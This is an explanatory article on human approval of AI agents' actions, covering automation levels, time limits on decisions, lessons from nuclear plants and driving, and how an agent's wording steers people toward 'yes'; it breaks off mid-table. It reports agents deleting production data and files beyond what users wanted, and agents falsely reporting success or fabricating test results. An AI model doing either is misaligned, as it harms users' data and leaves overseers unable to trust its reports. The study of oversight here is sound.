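# Human approval of fast automated decisions: short decision times and one-word approvals

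## What human approval of an automated action is meant to achieve

Human approval is a safeguard in which an automated system prepares an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Plant operators, doctors, traders and soldiers work with versions of it. It has also become a common way to supervise AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out several steps by themselves, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. The approver may have only seconds to decide, or hundreds of requests to review, and researchers disagree about how much protection approval provides under those conditions.

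Suppose a small company lets an AI agent look after its customer database. One afternoon the agent tells the engineer on duty that it has found 40,000 duplicate records and has a clean-up ready to run. Its message ends with "just say the word". The engineer types "yes", and the agent deletes the records.

Any approval of this sort has six steps. The agent detects a condition, here records that look alike. It proposes a response, here deletion, though it could have proposed moving the records to an archive. It then sends an approval request, a message asking a person to permit a proposed action (in software, also called a permission prompt). The engineer judges the proposal and answers, and the agent acts. A mistake in detection is hard to notice in the later steps. If the agent has mistaken two customers with the same name for one, the request still looks like a routine clean-up, and the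 engineer's judgement is the last chance to catch the error.

One-word approval is a convenient name for requests in which the system has everything ready, offers one course of action, and needs only a yes to start. The phrase "just say the word" describes this way of asking, but it is ordinary English, not an established technical term.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a real database in a similar way. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and believed it was deleting some newly created cloud resources. The agent then said it would switch to "terraform destroy" because this would be "cleaner and simpler". That command removes infrastructure through Terraform, the tool that had created it, and Grigorev found it logical that Terraform should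 remove what it had created. The command took down the live course platform and its database. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to treat the production system as duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev's reasoning about the method of deletion was sound, but he failed to detect the problem, which he could have done by asking which resources the command covered.

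### Approval, veto and full automation

Grigorev writes that he "didn't stop the agent", and failing to stop an action is different from permitting it. A human-in-the-loop system cannot act until a person approves, while a human-on-the-loop system acts unless a person stops it. Under full automation, nobody takes part in the decision, though somebody may learn of it afterwards.

Other writers define "human-in-the-loop" slightly differently. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue for AI products, reserves the term for applications that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for any system in which people take part by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labelling data. Under this broader definition, a vendor's promise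 to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee that anyone can prevent a particular action.

A finer scale, with ten levels of automation, existed long before AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces the list in the wording that later researchers made standard. Its levels match the newer terms roughly as follows.

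| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | No automation |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Human in the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Human on the loop |
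| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Full automation |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Full automation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | Full automation |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | Full automation |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the engineer is at lunch, a level 5 system leaves the records alone, while a level 6 system deletes them when the time runs out. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, makes the same distinction between "approval" and "override" authority. He warns that a person with override authority may not be able to step in soon enough, and that stepping in may itself make the system unstable.

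The scale describes little beyond who has authority. Miller points out that a supervisor also chooses how large a task to delegate and how many resources to provide. Telling a subordinate to "get me to LAX on Monday" delegates far more than dictating the airline, the website and the hire car, even if the subordinate needs final approval in both cases. In the database example, "clean up the customer records" and "delete these 212 rows" can both be level 5 requests, but a yes to the first covers many decisions that the engineer never sees. The level can also vary within a job. In Miller's example of an aircraft that photographs a target, the automation might need approval to take off, then have full authority over the flight, and only recommend how to take the picture.

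Shneiderman objects to the ten-level scale because it puts human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line, which implies that more of one always means less of the other. He wants designers to seek a great deal of both, as in elevators and cameras, which are heavily automated but still leave people feeling in charge. He also reports that Sheridan was surprised to find the levels "taken more seriously than were expected". These are fair criticisms of the levels as a plan for building machines, but the levels are still useful for the narrower purpose of stating what a given yes, or a given silence, will set off. Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, must act before anyone could intervene, so their safety has to come from careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

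### What a reviewer needs

A system can meet the definition of level 5 even when the human's approval is worthless. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define when oversight is effective. They take its main aim to be reducing risk, and derive from this four conditions for a person to reliably avert a harm: causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (the person knows of the danger and of that action), self-control (the person is able to carry the action through) and fitting intentions (the person wants to). They count a reviewer as effective if and only if all four hold.

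For an approval, causal power means the authority to refuse, so the engineer's "no" has to stop the deletion. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards objections by default. An agent that responded to a refusal by running another command with the same effect would also turn "no" into a pseudo-option. Halting a whole production line may be unattractive because it is expensive, but it is a real option if the person at the button can do it.

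Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, which is far less than knowing everything. The reviewer has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. The engineer needs to know which records the agent has marked, how it matched them, and whether a backup exists. A message with a total and the word "clean-up" contains none of this. Grigorev also lacked epistemic access, because although he could have stopped the command, he did not know that it reached the production system.

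Self-control covers attention as well as free choice. A person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles through an uneventful shift may be unable to stay focused, and Sterz and colleagues would then call the oversight ineffective, however good the controls. Attention can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is most likely with a system that performs well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to other work. Approval fatigue is a related decline in attention as approval requests repeat. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who approve prompt after prompt so that the work can continue, and who stop looking closely at what they approve. Measuring how many harmful proposals a tired reviewer approves requires experiments that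 mix them with harmless ones.

A reviewer with fitting intentions has a reason to care. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them, two duties that can conflict. Users of AI agents nearly always face a similar conflict because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, the person supervising the agent also wants the task finished. If office rules also require a written report for every override, a reviewer who expects trouble explaining a refusal may approve a doubtful action. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on job design, suggests that more satisfying oversight work could make the right intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

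The four conditions leave out competence and time, though common sense would include both. Sterz and colleagues omit competence deliberately, because they treat it as something that helps a reviewer meet the four conditions, not as a fifth condition. An incompetent reviewer may still never meet them. Competence can also decline as automation takes over more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get for the moment when they must step in. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence is self-reported, so it is stronger evidence that skills decline than of how much they decline.

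Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as undermining the other conditions. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and a split second may be too short even to press the button. But they think a very fast decision can still be effective oversight. In one of their examples, somebody sees that a factory robot is milliseconds from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, and they count this as a real decision and as effective oversight. The person at the robot can already see everything that matters, whereas the engineer has to open the database and compare records, which takes minutes and is impossible when the request expects an answer in ten seconds.

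Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" vague in the definition. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. They also do not claim that people usually meet the conditions. In some of the studies they review, operators caught the machine's errors, while in others, people missed wrong outputs or overrode correct ones.

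### Preventing harm, expressing a wish, assigning responsibility

Human approval is meant to do more than reduce risk. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to several traditions, including aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, and the debate over autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts. With AI agents, the user takes on both roles and also has preferences about how the task turns out. A single "yes" may therefore have to prevent harm, express what the user wants and establish who is responsible, and it can do one of these while failing at the others.

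When approval is meant to prevent harm, the engineer's yes is a factual judgement that the records are duplicates and that nothing depends on them. That judgement can be wrong, and someone who knows the database better could correct it. Approval can also express what the user wants. If the agent has matched the records perfectly and the only open question is whether the company wants to keep old customer histories, no outside expert can answer it, and a user with no technical skill is the right person to ask. But the same user, sincerely wanting a smaller database, may approve a command that also erases the invoices, so an approval can express the user's wish accurately without preventing harm. Conversely, a cautious administrator who refuses every deletion keeps the data safe but never gives the user what they asked for.

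Misreading an approval can affect more than a single request, because developers may train later models on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers count a tired user's quick yes as evidence of a good proposal, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries over ones that help a reviewer find mistakes. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

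Responsibility is the easiest of the three to show on paper. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for people who build agents, recommends logging each approval with a timestamp and the reviewer's identity. Such a log shows who answered and when, but not what they understood. Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which are all of their conditions for effective oversight except good intentions. By this account, an engineer who had no means of learning what the command would delete would not be morally responsible for preventing the loss, even if the log named them. A saboteur who knew what it would delete would be fully responsible but useless as a safeguard. The account also lets several people share responsibility, so the engineer's approval does not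 clear the company that deployed the agent. The law may assign responsibility differently, and Sterz and colleagues caution against reading their definition as a legal one. They also report that critics of oversight suspect the human reviewer serves mainly to make an imperfect system look legitimate.

Who should approve an action depends on the purpose of the approval. If it is meant to express the user's wishes, only the user can give it. For preventing harm, Mitchell and colleagues recommend a reviewer who has the expertise to evaluate the output and gains nothing from its approval. In the example, this rules out the engineer who wants the duplicates removed. The purposes also conflict over how often to ask for approval. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", and advises pausing the agent only where human judgement changes the outcome, with enough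 context and a defined time in which to answer. A company that only wants a complete record has no such reason to limit requests, because each one adds another entry with a name beside it.

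## How the time left for a human decision is used up

When an approval request appears on a screen, part of the time for dealing with the problem has already gone. The machine has spent some of it detecting that something was wrong and some of it working out a response, and it will need more to carry the response out. The person gets whatever remains. This available time runs from the moment the request reaches the reviewer to the last moment at which an answer can still change the outcome. As a sum, it is

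A = H − d − p − x

where A is the available time and H is the whole period from the first detectable sign of trouble to irreversible harm. The machine takes d for detection, p for planning and x for execution. Execution comes after the answer, but it still shortens the available time, because a yes that arrives ten seconds before the harm is useless if the response takes thirty seconds to work.

The required time, R, is how long the reviewer takes to notice the request, understand it, decide and answer. Approval can prevent the harm only if R is no longer than the available time, A. Both times vary from one occasion to the next, so a designer needs to know how often people will answer in time, which an average response time does not show.

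### An example with 120 seconds

Suppose the small company with the customer database also has an AI agent watching its network. An intruder breaks in, and the customer records will be lost 120 seconds after the first suspicious login. The agent needs 10 seconds to recognise the attack and 20 seconds to plan a response, which is to cut the database off from the network. Cutting it off takes 30 seconds. That leaves the engineer on duty 120 − 10 − 20 − 30 = 60 seconds to decide.

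Saying yes to a false alarm would take down the company's website for nothing, so the engineer wants to look at the logins first. Suppose the required time R has a median of 80 seconds. The median answer then comes 20 seconds too late, but some engineers will be quicker, and the share who answer in time depends on how widely R varies.

Response times tend to have a long tail, since nobody can answer in less than zero seconds and a few people take several times as long as the rest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. Its spread depends on a parameter called sigma. With a sigma of 0.5, about two-thirds of the engineers' answers would take between 49 and 132 seconds. The share of answers that arrive in time is

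Φ(ln(A / median R) / sigma)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For the engineer, ln(60/80) is −0.288, dividing by 0.5 gives −0.575, and Φ of that is 0.28. About 28% of answers arrive in time.

Suppose a faster AI model cuts planning from 20 seconds to 2. If the agent sends its request as soon as the plan is ready and nothing else changes, the engineer has 78 seconds to answer, and the share of timely answers rises to about 48%. A faster model can therefore make human approval more useful by leaving more time for it.

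Even if detection, planning and execution took no time, the engineer would have only the full 120 seconds, and 21% of answers would still come too late. For 95% of answers to arrive in time, the engineer would need about 182 seconds, longer than the whole attack. The company would have to shorten R, perhaps by showing the suspicious logins in the request itself, or lengthen H, perhaps by slowing the intruder's connection while the engineer looks.

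### Where the saved seconds go

Faster planning gives the engineer more time to decide only if the company keeps the saved time for that decision. The company may have good reasons to use the time for something else, and an attacker may take it away. In the table, planning takes 2 seconds in every row after the first, and one other thing changes at a time.

| Situation | Available time | Answers in time |
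|---|---|---|
| Original example, with 20 s of planning | 60 s | 28% |
| The engineer gets all the saved time | 78 s | 48% |
| The attacker needs only 90 s to do the damage | 48 s | 15% |
| Two urgent proposals share the engineer's time equally | 39 s each | 8% |
| The company accepts answers for only 30 s | 30 s | 2% |

In the third row, the attacker has also bought faster software, so the engineer is still worse off than before, even though the company has improved its own agent. Military planners face the same problem. The sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it is called a "kill chain". *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, questions how much real-time control people can provide when kill chains shrink from hours to minutes or even seconds.

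A company might choose the 30-second limit because harm often builds up gradually. If the intruder copies more records every second, waiting for the engineer lets more records be stolen even when the answer arrives before the final deadline. Competition can also push companies to shorten the time for approval. A firm that waits a minute for each approval may lose business to one that waits ten seconds, and once the machine's own steps take almost no time, human review is the slowest part of the process and the obvious one to shorten.

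The firm can also use the faster machine to produce more proposals. In the example, the median required time is 80 seconds, but a long tail of slow answers raises the mean to about 91. One engineer working without a break can therefore handle about 40 requests an hour. If the agent sends 50, the backlog grows by ten every hour. After the first hour, a new request waits about 15 minutes before the engineer looks at it, and a faster planning step does not shorten that wait.

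Offices already show signs of this pressure. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times, so the number of changes can grow much faster than the number of people allowed to approve them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can arise when many agents interact. Neither source measures how often organisations give saved time to the reviewer rather than use it elsewhere. The argument that they will usually use it elsewhere depends on incentives, which a regulator or a cautious company could change.

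### Time and reliability in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate whether operators will respond in time, because a plant's safety case may depend on it. A standard work in their field, human reliability analysis, is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, from Sandia National Labs. It gives methods for identifying possible human errors and estimating their probability, so that analysts can include them alongside pump and valve failures in a risk assessment of the whole plant.

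Analysts in this field use time-reliability curves, which relate the time a crew has to the probability that it will not have responded. The probability falls as the time increases. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* sets out one such method, the Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiment, which gives the probability of no response as

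Pc = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ]

Here T½ is the crew's median response time, and T is the time window minus the time needed to carry out the action once the crew has identified it. The calculation is the same as in the network example, except that it gives the probability that the crew fails to respond in time. With 60 seconds available, a median of 80 seconds and a sigma of 0.5, Pc is 72%. The formula covers only whether the crew responds in time. It counts a prompt but wrong action as a response, so an estimate of overall safety needs a separate allowance for mistakes.

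Some methods account for a shortage of time more crudely. In a draft of the Idaho National Engineering & Environmental Laboratory's *SPAR HRA Human Error Worksheet* (1999), the analyst rates the conditions that affect a task, and these ratings raise or lower the estimated chance of failure. If the time for diagnosis is inadequate, the worksheet sets the probability of failure at 1.0. The rule is sensible for an action that nobody could finish in time, but the analyst has to decide what counts as inadequate when only some responses would be finished in time. In the network example, 60 seconds is too short for 72% of responses.

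The US nuclear regulator has made the comparison of available and required time a practical test. The test has its origins in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which damaged cables for both the main safety equipment and its backups. The rules that followed required plants to keep such cables apart, for example with a wall able to resist fire for three hours. In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material turned out not to last as long as required, and some plants planned, without approval, to compensate by sending operators to work equipment by hand during a fire. The regulator then had to decide when these manual actions could replace a fire barrier.

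The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) defines available time as the period from the cue for an action to the point when adverse consequences would occur if nobody acted. That period must cover both diagnosis time, in which operators evaluate the data and decide to act, and implementation time, in which they fetch equipment, walk to the right place, do the work and check that it had the intended effect. In the network example, the available time under this definition would be 90 seconds, including the 30 seconds of execution.

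The Commission also distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. An action is feasible if operators can complete it within the available time, and one success in three attempts is enough to show this. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under varying conditions. Approval of the network response is therefore feasible but unreliable at the engineer's 28%, and also at the 48% that faster planning achieves. A vendor who demonstrates one successful approval to a customer has likewise shown only that approval is feasible.

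Plants have to run timed demonstrations, but the Commission does not accept the measured time as the time a real fire would require. In a real fire, an operator may find a locked door or a stiff handwheel, or have to put on breathing apparatus. Smoke and noise slow people down, crews differ in how they work together, and the person the plan depends on may be on the far side of the site when the alarm sounds. Plants therefore need to allow extra time beyond the measured time, including enough to recover from an initial mistake. The Commission convened a panel of experts in 2004 to work out suitable margins. Someone reviewing a software action may also have to find a password, open a second system or ask a colleague what a server does, and a short trial with a prepared volunteer will miss all of these delays.

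When operators have several hours for a simple task, the Commission expects the justification to be easy. When they have "tens of minutes, at most" for a complicated task, it asks for much more rigorous analysis and accepts that its pass-or-fail method may be unable to settle the question. An approval request that expires after ten seconds allows far less time than the method was designed for.

Making part of the decision in advance can save time. The Commission calls an action preventive if operators take it as soon as they know where the fire is, without further diagnosis, because the procedure already specifies it. Before taking a reactive action, they must notice that equipment has gone wrong and work out the remedy. In the network example, the company could agree beforehand that a certain pattern of logins always justifies disconnecting the database. The engineer would then only have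 to confirm the pattern, which takes less time than weighing the whole response.

### How quickly drivers take over

Research on automated driving offers many more measurements of people who must respond at short notice. Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the interval from the signal, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button. The 520 average takeover times reported for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

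The 2.72-second average measures the time to a driver's first action. Before acting, the driver goes through several stages, including looking at the road and putting hands and feet back in position, but may still press the brake before understanding why the car asked for help. Taking over successfully takes longer. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review that judged less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver to do this, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. Those figures are roughly three to four times the average first reaction.

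Averages also don't show how long the slowest people take, which matters most for safety. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, lecture slides on the same research, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the group averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also stress that the analysis covered how long people took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards.

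The circumstances of the request made a large difference. In experiments that compared two conditions directly, holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average. Having the eyes closed beforehand added 1.19 seconds, and a sound or vibration cut 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual request. The last two results are each based on five or fewer studies. Much of this concerns the first part of R, noticing the request. An approval message that appears silently in a browser tab is likely to cause a similar delay, though the driving studies do not show how long it would be.

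Drivers responded a full second faster to the second takeover request in an experiment than to the first. The overall average therefore seems somewhat optimistic for real roads, where a request may come after months without one. Participants in a takeover experiment also have reason to expect a request. Almost all of the studies used a driving simulator, and only five took place in a real car.

Zhang and colleagues also found that people respond faster when they have less time. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average when urgency was high and 3.95 seconds when it was low. In another review they summarise, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds to respond, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6 and 3.04 when they had 7, or between 38% and 51% of the time they had. Some of the slower responses may therefore come from drivers who saw no need to hurry, and Zhang and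 colleagues call for research that separates the ability to take over from the motivation to do so.

This is a valid objection to the network example, which keeps the engineer's median at 80 seconds however much time is left. With a countdown on the screen, the engineer would probably answer sooner, and more than 28% of answers would arrive before the deadline. But the driving research suggests that quicker responses may also be worse. In one of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, longer time budgets were associated with slower but better takeovers. An approval that arrives in time is useful only if the judgement behind it is sound, and an engineer who answers in 50 seconds instead of 80 may have skipped a check.

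The lognormal shape has better support. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted average takeover times better than a normal distribution, and that conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread. In one study they cite, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 9.3, which corresponds to a lognormal sigma of about 0.45, close to the 0.5 in the example. Drivers in another study, who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign, took 0.87 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.24, or a sigma of about 0.27. If the engineers' times varied proportionally as little as those drivers' times, only about 14% would answer within 60 seconds, because fewer of them would be much faster than the median of 80 seconds.

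### Why someone who has not been following needs longer

A driver who takes over can see most of what matters through the windscreen. Someone who takes over a chemical process, or has to approve the next step in an hour of work by an AI agent, needs to know what has already happened. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which concerns process plants and aircraft, explains why this is hard to learn at the last moment. Its central argument is that automation leaves people with a task they could do only if they had been in control all along.

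An operator running a process by hand keeps a picture of it in memory. Bainbridge points out that this picture contains little raw data and consists of predictions and decisions that will be useful later. For example, the operator knows that a temperature is rising because a valve was opened ten minutes ago, and that the temperature should soon level off. Human-factors researchers now call this situation awareness. It takes time to build, and Bainbridge reports that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.

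Someone called in by an alarm does not have that half hour. Bainbridge concludes that a person who must act quickly can act only on minimum information, and cannot make decisions based on wide knowledge of the plant until they have had time to check and think. The habit at the time of arriving a quarter to half an hour early does not establish how long an operator needs after an alarm, but it does show that experienced people thought it worth coming in early to learn the state of a process they already knew well.

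People are poor at watching a screen continuously, so asking the operator to do so does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, and the operator's attention is free to wander until one sounds. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

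Automation can also use up time before the alarm. A controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady, so the trend becomes visible only when the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. Detection takes longer while H stays the same, and the operator gets the problem late and in its most difficult form. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor the process they control for unusual changes, and that they fail obviously.

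Automation also lengthens R because operators lose practice. According to Bainbridge, an operator who is out of practice may overshoot when bringing a process to a new level and then have to correct it. The operator must wait to see what each action does, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or the last correction. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

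When the computer recommends an action, the operator has less of this work to do but also has to check the recommendation. Bainbridge expects people to react more slowly when following advice than when they generate the sequence of actions themselves. She also describes an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Similarly, a conscientious engineer who is asked to approve a complete proposal still needs time to work out whether disconnecting the database is right and to follow how the agent reached that conclusion.

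Bainbridge's remedy conflicts with the pressure to move faster. She argues that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. A company could apply this to an AI agent by having it stop at intervals so that a reviewer can catch up. These pauses would shorten R, but they would use machine time and reduce the speed for which the company bought the agent.

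Strauch (2017), in an article that borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, found that the problems Bainbridge raised remained unresolved more than three decades later, despite the research she inspired and many accident investigations. This supports her diagnosis but does not show that every automated system suffers equally. Bainbridge herself allows for large differences between processes, mainly in how fast they go wrong.

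Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable if a process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic, which requires frequent training on a realistic simulator. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, even an operator who had been following closely could not help, so the process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

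## How the wording of a request makes "yes" the easy answer

A prompt approval can still permit the wrong thing, because the engineer can judge only what the request contains. The agent's message about the 40,000 duplicate records offers one course of action, already fully prepared. The agent also wrote the description of the deletion it proposes. The engineer can agree in one word but has to explain a refusal, and the message doesn't specify how much a yes would permit. These features make approval easier and hide information the engineer would want.

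### Offers at the end of an answer

This form is familiar from chatbots. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* complains about answers that end with an offer, such as to put the information in a table. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an Atlantic article in which Lila Shroff described ChatGPT offering her one headache remedy after another, each supposedly quicker than the last. These anecdotes show that chatbots do this, but not how often.

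*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) is a study of how users respond to dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. In one of its test scenarios, a programmer wants only an explanation of a bug and has told the assistant not to write code. The assistant explains the bug, then asks whether the programmer would like help fixing it. Accepting such an offer in a chat takes a little reading time, but if the assistant can run commands, the same short answer can lead it to change files.

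A small experiment suggests that a company's instructions can affect these offers. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) compared replies in five buying situations, with and without instructions to act as a seller. Two of the five replies proposed a concrete next step without the instructions, and all five did with them. This is weak evidence of a general effect, because three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance (2 × ½ × ½ × ½).

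In one case, the model recommended the right cable without the seller's instructions and did not mention an order. When given the instructions, it recommended the same cable and offered to ship it, although it had no tool for shipping anything. An offer to act is therefore poor evidence that the model can carry out the action.

### One option, with the work already done

When a request contains a single option, the engineer cannot see the alternatives, such as moving the records to an archive or deleting only those that match in every field. The choice is then between a clean-up and a cluttered database, and an engineer who wants a smaller database will probably say yes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a system could offer several courses of action at a consequential step, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, but they report no test of this design.

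People sometimes approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could set standing rules, which are permissions fixed in advance for a whole class of actions. They chose "ask" for most of the rules, then approved many actions outside their original requests when the agent asked. The result shows that a question at the moment of action can be a weak limit on what an agent does. It does not isolate the effect of wording, however, and some participants may have been happy with the extra work.

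When an agent asks for approval after it has finished preparing, the choices it made along the way are hard to see. To produce its list, the agent had to decide what counts as a match and which record of each pair to keep. The engineer could have set the matching rule in a minute at the start, but now has to infer it from 40,000 results, and refusing would waste the work already done.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. The preference is reasonable because an early mistake can spread through the rest of a task and force a restart, but it does not show that the participants would have caught more mistakes.

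### Who writes the summary

The word "duplicate" in the agent's message is already a conclusion. "Records with the same name and postcode" would describe what the agent found and let the engineer decide whether they are duplicates. If the agent has confused two customers, its summary will repeat the confusion. Somebody might also deliberately make a harmful request look routine. Both are reasons to have a source of information besides the agent.

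Agents can be badly wrong about their own actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated damage. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by producing fake test results. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

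These figures show that an agent can describe a harmful action as a success, but not how often ordinary summaries are inaccurate, because they come from cases that had already gone wrong. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of 115 software practitioners said they doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

### Approving a command without seeing its effect

Zhong and colleagues also looked for the causes of the damage, and a single report could have several. The AI model contributed to the damage in 168 of the 290 reports, for instance by deleting files that the user wanted to archive. The harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and is supposed to restrain them, contributed in 218 reports, and failures of user review contributed in 105.

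Of those 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval, including by people who had switched on what users call "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. Approval requests that did not tell the user enough were a problem in 31 reports. Some reports involved both.

Only the 31 reports directly concern what a request contained. In YOLO mode there are no requests, although Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to turn it on. The study also cannot be used to estimate how risky approval is. Most of the reports are from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and somebody who has lost files is more likely to post there than somebody who refused a bad command. The reports also do not show how many agent sessions ended without trouble.

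One of the reports concerns the command "python3 setup.py", which runs the Python code in the file setup.py, usually with the same access to files as the user. The approval request looks the same whether the script installs a library or deletes a folder. A user who approves the command therefore authorises everything in the script, including parts they have never read.

Reading the script may not be enough, because it can run other scripts. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a command builds a software project that depends on a malicious package. Building the project may also run a hidden script that reads the user's private login key, but the request would contain only the ordinary build command.

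A full command can also be hard to understand. In one example from the study, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file. The approval request contained a dense script with several parts, and one option was to approve it and not be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files. Choosing that option to change one word would also have permitted later edits with the same command.

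As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent work but holds back its changes and shows the user which files it has created, altered or deleted. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents that could inspect the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed the damage. YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to accept or reject, but this does not show whether a person would have spotted the harm. Rejecting changes cannot undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before it lets an agent open sensitive files.

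### What practitioners read, and what their "no" covers

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then ran their survey, in which 107 of the 115 respondents answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. When looking at a request, 31.8% check the file it names and 25.2% focus on the command or title.

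Most respondents (76.6%) said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The wording of a request therefore matters, because someone who would examine a "deletion" may skim a "clean-up", especially if cleaning up was the original task.

These are self-reports, and they probably overstate how carefully people read. The researchers also recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for all practitioners.

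A refusal takes more thought than an approval because the problem remains. If the engineer types "no", the database stays cluttered and the agent needs new instructions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people prefer redirecting an assistant to refusing it. The researchers used AI models to find 395 cases in real conversations where the assistant had proposed how it would proceed, and classified the users' responses.

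| User's response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on in a way that implied acceptance | 163 | 41.3% |
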